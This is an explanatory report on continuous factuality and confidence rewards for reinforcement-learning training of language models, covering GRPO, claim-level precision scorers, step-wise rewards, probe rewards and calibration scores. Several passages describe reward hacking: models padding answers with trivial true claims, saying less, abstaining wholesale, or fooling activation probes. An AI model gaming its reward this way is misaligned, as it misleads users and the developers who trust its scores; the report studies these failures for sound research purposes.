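# Continuous rewards for factuality and consistency in language model training, and how they fail

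## What these rewards measure and how they train a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. A binary reward takes one of two values, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning rely on binary rewards. A continuous reward can take many values on a scale. Researchers have turned to continuous rewards largely in the hope of reducing hallucination, the production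 of plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a model answers the request "Give the town and year of Emmy Noether's birth" four times. The correct answer is Erlangen, 1882. The model's first answer is "Erlangen, 1882", but it guessed the year. Its other answers are "Erlangen, 1885", "I don't know" and "Göttingen, 1879". A verifier, the program or second model that judges whether an answer is correct, returns 1, 0, 0, 0.

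Those four numbers leave out most of what a reader would want to know. "Erlangen, 1885" earns the same 0 as "Göttingen, 1879", although it has the town right. The lucky guess earns the full 1, the same as if the model had known the date. "I don't know" (an abstention) misleads nobody but earns the same 0 as an invented answer. Damani and colleagues object to the standard reward on these last two grounds. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this reward to grading a multiple-choice test on accuracy alone, which rewards guessing because a wild guess may be right and a blank is sure to get nothing.

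Three kinds of score are meant to recover some of the missing information. Truth scores are based on claims, which are single checkable statements extracted from a response. The answer "Erlangen, 1885" contains two claims, one of them true. Confidence scores require the model to output a probability along with its answer, and they reward calibration, the match between that probability and how often such answers are right. Consistency scores measure whether a response agrees with a source document, with what the model appears to have learned, or with its other answers to the same question. Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, because a model can give the same wrong year four times, but some consistency scores need no reference answer.

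### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes the training cycle in detail, and an outline follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample a group of complete responses to each prompt from the current policy, and record the probability of every token.
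3. Score each response with the reward.
4. Compare each score with the average for its group. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that every token in an above-average response becomes more probable and every token in a below-average one less so. A cap, typically about 20% either way, limits how far one update can usefully push a token's probability.

The updated policy then writes the next batch. Step 2 takes most of the time, because the model has to produce whole responses token by token.

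Most versions of the loop add a cost for drifting away from the starting model. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the goal this way for a factuality reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

Here E is the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, r is the reward, and π₀ is a reference model, normally the one that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are identical. A larger weight β penalizes this movement more heavily. The whole second term is called the KL penalty, and it is meant to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure.

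*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates the divergence token by token as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is about 0.19 if training has doubled a token's probability and about 0.31 if training has halved it. It is then multiplied by β, which varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for the smaller, and Damani and colleagues trained with no KL penalty. How well a reward holds up under training therefore depends partly on β.

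### Advantages, and groups that yield none

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm in step 4, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group instead. All responses in a group answer the same prompt, so the comparison also cancels out the prompt's difficulty. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

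Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. *SPPO* (2026) gives the general form for 0/1 rewards when a share p of the group is right: √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. A single right answer among 64 would thus have an advantage of nearly 8. (Software that computes the standard deviation with N − 1 in place of N gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the group of four. The directions are the same.)

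The table sets these advantages beside those from a simple graded reward, the share of the two requested facts that the response gets right.

| Response | 0/1 reward | Advantage | Share right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Erlangen, 1882" (lucky) | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| "Erlangen, 1885" | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| "Göttingen, 1879" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

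In its basic form, GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response. The 0/1 reward therefore makes both the correct town, "Erlangen", and the wrong year in the half-true answer less likely, while the graded reward makes both more likely. The graded reward also puts "I don't know" further below the average reward. Partial credit lets the reward count true claims in a partly wrong answer, but it doesn't change how abstentions and lucky guesses are treated unless the designer scores those too.

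The stronger case for a graded reward comes from groups in which every response scores the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?", and OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked about this date, gave three different wrong answers. If those answers formed a GRPO group, their rewards would be 0, 0, 0. Each reward would equal the mean and the standard deviation would be zero, so the advantage formula would give 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations in setting the advantage to zero in this case, and notes that with 0/1 rewards it happens exactly when the responses are all right or all wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective then has zero gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty term, if the run uses one. The model therefore learns nothing from the reward, although the group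 took as much compute to generate as any other.

How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the prompt and the size of the group. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the samples are independent, all G responses in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and under 1% when p is 0.5. Larger groups make equal rewards less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, which lowers the 66% to about 4% but requires generating eight times as many responses. If the model answers a question correctly only 1% of the time, all 64 samples are wrong more than half the time.

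Verma explains that a prompt produces a gradient only when some of the model's answers to it are right and some are wrong. As the model improves, it gets more prompts right every time, while it still gets the hardest ones wrong every time. His first serious run logged a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether evidence supports a statement, reports that under a binary reward the standard deviation within groups fell to about 0.05 after 350 steps. If eight 0/1 rewards are not all the same, their standard deviation is at least 0.35, so if the 0.05 is an average over groups, at most about one group in seven still produced a gradient.

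A model can still learn when many groups are uniform. Verma also describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. His team had already written the order to stop the run when they saw that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result for learned rewards. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward's variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over the starting policy's responses. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold, however accurately the reward ranks the responses. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters met neither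 assumption, but the results are consistent with the proof. In some cases, an inexact reward with higher variance trained a better model than the true reward did.

The first argument for graded scores is that two wrong answers can be wrong by different amounts. If the four answers about Noether had been "Erlangen, 1885", "Erlangen, 1880", "Göttingen, 1879" and "Munich, 1890", a 0/1 reward would have given four zeros and no gradient. The share-right reward gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which produces advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. But Kalai's birthday is a single claim, so counting claims could not separate three wrong dates. The difference would have to come from something else, such as the model's stated confidence. *SEVA* makes the related point that training stalls in the same way under any reward, binary or not, that varies little within the group.

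Partial credit can also favour half-true answers over correct ones. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy in which the raw score behind each response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the response's advantage (here its reward minus the average). Suppose a half-true answer has probability 0.40 and reward 0.5, the right answer has probability 0.05 and reward 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the half-true answer's score grows at 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the right answer's at 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.04. With a 0/1 reward, the half-true answer would earn 0 and its score would fall. Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with middling rewards can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. Whether a graded reward speeds up learning therefore depends on the starting policy, and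 they demonstrate that partial credit can do harm when that policy is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

### Continuous in value, but seldom differentiable

It is tempting to suppose that a continuous reward lets training follow the slope of the score itself, as one follows a hillside upwards. For most factuality rewards this is wrong, and the mathematics of the loop shows why it does not need to be right. The expected reward for a prompt is a sum over all possible responses, Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y). The reward of a finished text is a fixed number, so only π changes when the weights change. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

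∇E[r] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

The slope on the right is that of the model's own log-probability, which training software computes exactly. The reward enters as a multiplier, whether it is 1 or 0.37. (GRPO puts the advantage in its place.)

Differentiating through the reward would fail at two points anyway. Text is discrete, so a small change in the weights can shift probability between "1882" and "1885", but no text lies halfway between them. The verifier is also usually a black box. Chen and colleagues' verifier, for example, retrieves passages from a store of web pages and uses a second language model to judge whether the response contradicts them, which gives a verdict but no gradient. Training without differentiating through the reward lets a designer use any score that a program can compute, but the policy learns only from the responses it samples, and a reward of 0.5 doesn't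 indicate which word to change.

A few scores are differentiable in the model's own probabilities, so training can optimise them directly. The Brier score can be used this way or as a reward. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Damani and colleagues use it inside GRPO by having the model write its confidence as text and a program calculate the penalty, which goes into the reward.

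Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead read off the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to each confidence level i from 0 to 100, and minimise

Σ qᵢ · (outcome − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model puts 70% probability on "90" and 30% on "20". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.579. Its slope with respect to each qᵢ is the squared error of that level, so one answer provides a training signal for all 101 levels, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward would reflect only the level the model wrote. Because the loss takes the answer's correctness as a fixed number from outside, it can correct the confidence but provides no slope towards a better answer.

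*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines both routes. The model writes its reasoning z, a program appends the reference answer a from the dataset, and the reward is π(a | x, z), the probability the model gives to that answer after that reasoning. The gradient has two parts. The first uses the reward to weight the update to the sampled reasoning, and the second differentiates the probability of the reference answer directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when only one answer string counts as correct, the expected gradient equals that of a 0/1 reward and its variance is no higher, so the training goal is unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, a test spanning many academic subjects, their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9%, against 47.0% for the version trained with a verifier.

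Gradients can also pass through a separate reward model under special conditions. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) works with models that fill in masked positions in a text, and gives the reward model a blend of possible tokens instead of a single chosen one. The reward model must accept such blends, and the mismatch between the blends and real text introduces its own error. This method does not work when the reward comes from a web search followed by a second model's verdict.

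### Proxies and what can go wrong with them

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Chen and colleagues call their own reward a proxy because a response that contradicts none of the retrieved passages may still be false.

Reward hacking is raising a proxy through behaviour that does not serve, or even harms, the goal it stands for. For example, a model rewarded for its share of true claims could write one safe, trivial claim instead of an informative answer. Verma warns that a reward with a range of values offers more opportunities for reward hacking than a binary one.

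Mode collapse happens when the policy concentrates on a few responses, or on one template, and loses the rest of its range. The training loop can make this worse, because a response that gains probability in one round is sampled more often in the next.

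## Scoring the truth of a long answer claim by claim

A model asked for a biography of Emmy Noether may write dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. A strict verdict on the whole text would give 0 to any answer that mixes true and false claims, including both biographies in the paper's opening example, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10.0%. Factual precision distinguishes them by dividing the number of supported claims by the number of claims extracted from the response. Computing it takes four steps.

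1. Split the response into claims.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim, from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
3. Have a verifier judge each claim against its evidence.
4. Divide the number of supported claims, F, by the total, T.

Researchers developed this pipeline in three evaluation tools between 2023 and 2024. The tools were built to compare finished models, and other researchers later turned them into training rewards.

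### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues applied the pipeline to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. Their definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact counts equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions reasonably well. Freelancers split and labelled biographies of 183 people for $4 per text. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models, scored 42.5% and 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. An automatic version, in which a language model does the splitting and judging, estimated these scores with an error below 2%. That error is for a model's average over many biographies, and the verifier's mistakes have less chance to cancel out when a training reward scores a single response.

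Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to cover other subjects. It kept FActScore's instructions for splitting text and added two steps. A language model first replaces vague references in each claim, such as "his", with names, and then discards claims that are not worth checking. The evidence comes from Google Search, and the judge was GPT-3.5, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *FactAlign* (2024) replaced the search engine with a Wikipedia retriever to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82, so changing the source of evidence affected rejections more than acceptances.

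Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both tools treat all text as checkable. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and it split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that the museum is a place. Such claims are almost always true, so they raise the score without adding information. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state in enough detail to check, and it skips advice, opinion and fiction. Its extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can resolve pronouns without SAFE's rewriting step. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and the verifier receives up to ten results. Three raters compared the claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

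### Ten claims, eight of them supported

Suppose a response about Noether contains 10 claims and the verifier finds support for 8. Plain precision is F/T = 8/10 = 0.80. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use a smoothed form, F/(T + 1), which gives 8/11, or 0.73. They add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims.

The extra 1 also reduces the advantage of very short answers. A single true claim scores 1.00 under the plain formula but 0.50 under the smoothed one, while the score for fifty true claims drops only from 1.00 to 0.98. The correction is weak, though, because three safe claims still score 0.75, above the ten-claim answer's 0.73. Under either formula, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being judged supported is higher than the current score. Adding a claim with a 75% chance to the ten-claim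 answer would therefore, on average, slightly lower its plain score of 0.80 and slightly raise its smoothed score of 0.73.

Now let the verifier misjudge two of the ten claims.

| Verifier's mistakes | F | F/T | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Rejects two true claims | 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Accepts two false claims | 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One mistake of each kind | 8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

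GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a verifier with the same error rates on all of them does limited damage. If it accepts a true claim with probability s and a false one with probability f, a response with true precision P has an expected score of f + (s − f) · P. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, responses with true precisions of 0.8 and 0.5 score 0.78 and 0.60 on average. The gap narrows, but the more accurate response still scores higher. The order can reverse if s and f depend on the kind of claim. A verifier that accepts vague statements more readily than exact dates can score a vague response above a more accurate one, and training would then reinforce the vagueness.

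Retrieval also adds errors, because the verifier judges a claim only against what the search returned. Song and colleagues asked annotators to judge 320 claims against their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for 42%, usually because the claim was too general or because no result addressed all of it. VeriScore merges the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. Of the 144 claims in that class, the annotators had marked 9 as contradicted and 7 as having results both for and against them. A model trained on this score therefore loses reward for true but obscure statements as well as for false ones.

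Min and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had been labelled unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong. In one case, Wikipedia confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but on the newspaper's page rather than his.

### Why recall has no reliable score

Recall is the share of the relevant facts that a response includes. Measuring it requires a complete list of those facts, and for an open question such as "Who was Emmy Noether?" nobody has one. SAFE and VeriScore substitute a fixed number K, the count of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. VeriScore then computes

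R = min(F/K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is precision. For the ten-claim answer, F1@K is 0.89 if K is 8 and 0.53 if K is 20. *HalluLens* gives published scores that move just as far. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the tested models produced for each type of prompt. K therefore reflects how much models usually write. It doesn't account for how much there is to say about a particular person, or for whether a response left out the most important fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

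Without a dependable measure of recall, a model can raise its score by saying less if the claims it omits are more likely to be false than the ones it keeps. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly lower in the later parts of a biography, and that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If both false claims in the example come in the second half, stopping after five claims raises precision from 0.80 to 1.00 but also discards three true claims.

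Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the most precise of ten sampled responses to each prompt. Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In a GRPO run that rewarded only smoothed precision, supported claims instead rose to 30.0, though some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

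FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, which is workable for an evaluation, but GRPO requires a reward for every response. The reward F/(T + 1) gives a refusal 0, the same as a response containing only ten false claims.

### From ranked pairs to fresh samples

The first training methods to use these scores employed them only to rank responses. Tian and colleagues in 2023, and Lin and colleagues in 2024 with a method called FLAME, scored a model's responses in advance and used the scores to build pairs of a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

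−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, like the weight of the KL penalty, limits how far the policy may move from the starting model π₀. The loss falls as the policy makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. The formula doesn't include the scores, so a pair with precisions of 0.9 and 0.8 counts the same as a pair with 0.9 and 0.3.

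DPO can also teach a model to prefer shorter responses, because more factual responses tend to be shorter when they omit false statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their DPO baseline only on pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 10% and whose precisions differed by more than 0.1.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reran Tian and colleagues' method on Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tested it on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 76% to 43% and refusals rose from 21% to 56%. The percentages imply that correct answers dropped from seven to one. Answering short questions is a different skill from writing long answers, but the result shows that a lower error rate can come entirely from answering fewer questions.

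Another weakness of prepared pairs is that they contain the mistakes of the model that wrote them, while the policy starts to make different mistakes as it changes during training. GRPO scores what the current policy writes, so it can respond to these new mistakes. It was hard to use for long answers because the original VeriScore took about 2 minutes to score each response.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's average checking time to under 5 seconds per response. The original program worked largely in sequence, extracting claims from one sentence at a time. Their version extracts claims from all the sentences in one batch, runs the web searches without waiting for each to return, and verifies all the claims in parallel. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model did the extracting and verifying on 32 H100 graphics processors. Their training run used roughly 3,900 prompts with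 four responses each. Checking those responses one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. They kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to test whether the model had merely adapted to the verifier used in training.

The resulting model reached 68.1% precision, only slightly above the DPO baseline's 67.8%. The differences were larger in supported claims per response (29.0 against 25.7) and in how often a judge model preferred the answer to the starting model's (54.4% against 37.8%). These figures don't isolate the benefit of fresh samples, because the GRPO reward also included a term for relevance and the DPO pairs did not.

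### Scoring the steps of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the factual precision of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, was 10 and 13 percentage points below that of comparable non-reasoning models. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and its non-reasoning counterpart got right, and found that most of the errors came from false steps in the working. A reward for the final answer cannot penalize false steps when the answer happens to be right, so several groups have extended claim checking to the reasoning.

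Li and Ng's method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), treats each sentence of the working as a step. A small verifier compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question and returns 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. This avoids VeriScore's merging of contradicted and unconfirmed claims. The reward for a response with N steps is

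R = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1/N) · Σ step scores

A wrong answer reached through fully entailed steps thus earns 1, the same as a right answer reached through neutral ones. FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If a response has an advantage of 1.2, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −1.2. If its advantage is −0.6, the tokens of an entailed sentence get 0.6. All other tokens keep the response's advantage. Li and Ng argue that this always leaves a gradient when some sentence is entailed or contradicted, but under their formula there is none if the response's advantage is zero.

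Li and Ng trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and 8,000 mathematics problems. The version based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy at telling correct from hallucinated answers on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. These comparisons are with the model before this training, so the gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and Ng also plot FSPO against GRPO with the answer reward alone and against GRPO with the combined reward but no sentence-level adjustment. FSPO stays ahead of both baselines on HaluEval and a mathematics test.

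In KnowRL, Ren and colleagues add a precision score for the reasoning to two other terms:

R = format (1 or −1) + answer (2 if right, 1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong) + F/T

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the reasoning into facts and checks them against a knowledge base. Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal gains 2 points, while the precision term adds at most 1. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers to the 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Based on these percentages, the number of correct answers stayed at five.

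Ren and colleagues' ablations, runs that leave out or change part of the reward, suggest that the drop in errors did not come from the precision term. With the format reward alone, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Adding the precision term raised this to 80.7%, while adding the answer term instead lowered it to 60.7%. With all three terms but a refusal scored as −1, 78.7% of answers were wrong. Precision may have helped in other ways, since the run with only format and precision did best on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with 47.5% against 39.4% for format alone.

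Both methods need a neural verifier for every sentence or fact. CorVer, the method Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Math and Code*, uses co-occurrence counts instead. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and CorVer looks up how often the two occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence scores −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for 1 to 4 co-occurrences, 0 for 5 to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. This score is added only to that sentence's tokens, while every token in the response also receives a reward for the final answer and its format.

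In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. The count is a weak signal because CorVer discards the relation between subject and object. Noether was born in Erlangen and later taught in Göttingen, so both towns are likely to appear near her name many times. The false statement that she was born in Göttingen could therefore earn the full 0.1.

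CorVer nevertheless improved short-answer accuracy for all six models that Fan and colleagues trained, on all five of their main tests. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. The same training reached 32.6% without the word counts and 35.5% when the sentence scores were spread evenly over the whole response, so both the counts and the placement of the scores contributed. The factual precision of the reasoning rose less, from 83.7% to 85.0%. In Fan and colleagues' reruns on two other models, CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes to train, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO and 16 for KnowRL. FSPO came second in accuracy on every model they compared. KnowRL usually scored below the untrained model, partly because the tests gave no credit for refusals.

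### Reading the score from inside the model

A model's own activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may provide a cheaper way to check its claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to imitate the verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Two probes locate claims in a long answer and flag the likely false ones. The policy, Gemma-3-12B-IT, then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies that score by ratings for legibility and relevance. The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts at each repair, reduced hallucinations by 58%. The trained policy used without probes accounted for 10 points of that reduction, and it made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against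 63.6). Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search. Gemini also graded the final results, so errors it makes consistently would go unnoticed. A policy might also learn to produce activations that satisfy a probe without making its claims any truer. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model. They found no sign of the problem but caution that longer training could change that. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also proposes using internal signals as a training reward, for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

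## Scoring the confidence a model states

A model that has not learned Noether's birth year can guess a year, decline to answer, or give a year and state that it is uncertain. The 0/1 reward favours the guess, since a refusal earns no more than an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) attributes hallucination partly to this kind of grading. It argues that learning to predict the next word creates a statistical pressure towards false statements, and that evaluations based on accuracy then reward unwarranted guessing.

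A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that more capable models would still face this incentive because some questions are unanswerable. It also notes that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues consider a quiz with a confidence threshold t, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The average reward for an answer with a chance p of being right is therefore

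p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when p, the probability of being correct, equals the threshold t. It is positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. A model whose confidence matches p scores highest by answering only when its confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

With t = 0.5, the four answers about Noether in the report's opening example earn 1, −1, 0 and −1. The GRPO advantage of "I don't know" rises from −0.58 under the 0/1 reward to 0.30, while that of both wrong answers falls to −0.90. The penalty also creates a gradient in a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, where the 0/1 reward creates none because all four answers earn zero.

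This reward has three values, which puts it between a binary reward and a continuous one. It separates errors from abstentions, but the lucky "Erlangen, 1882" still earns the full 1. A reader of the answer learns only that the model's confidence was above t, and the designer had to choose t before training. Someone settling a bet and someone checking a drug dose would want different thresholds. Training can also stall, because if the policy abstains in all its responses to a hard question, every reward is 0 and the group has no gradient. (Some binary rewards can teach abstention too, such as one that penalizes only contradictions with retrieved text, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing.)

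### Proper scoring rules

A designer can avoid choosing a threshold by having the model state a probability c that its answer is right. The reward then has to rest on a proper scoring rule, so that stating the true chance p is the model's best policy. Damani and colleagues list three, the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. Written as penalties, the two most common are:

- Brier score: (1 − c)² if the answer is right, c² if it is wrong
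- log score: −ln c if the answer is right, −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

The average Brier penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which rearranges to

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls c, and the first term is zero only when c = p. Some penalties that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between c and the outcome, and p were 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

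The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer stated with 0.99 confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.999, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the log penalty rises to 6.9, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

A proper score alone does not reward knowledge. The term p(1 − p) remains even for a perfectly honest model, and it is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Brier score as the only reward, and again with only the log score. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

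### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the Brier score to the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

RLCR can give different rewards to wrong answers about Kalai's birthday, which counting claims could not do. If a model gives three wrong dates with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the rewards are −0.81, −0.36 and −0.01, and the advantages are −1.27, 0.10 and 1.17. The model would have learned nothing from this group with the 0/1 reward, but with RLCR it learns to state lower confidence.

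Subtracting the honest model's average penalty from its average correctness gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Damani and colleagues prove this and extend the result to other bounded proper scores, if the reward for correctness is large enough. The extension does not cover the log score, which is unbounded.

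RLCR is also closely related to the quiz, because averaging the quiz over many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence, as Tan and colleagues show. A stated confidence of c counts as an answer in every quiz with a threshold below c and as an abstention in the rest. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns a total of 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Other weightings make some thresholds matter more. Tan and colleagues built a range of such rewards, with penalties for overconfidence from light to heavy, and the trained models' errors in confidence mostly followed the same order.

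Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training. One training set was a modified HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs, but two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence. The other training set contained 15,000 mathematics problems.

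To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
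| HotpotQA | six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

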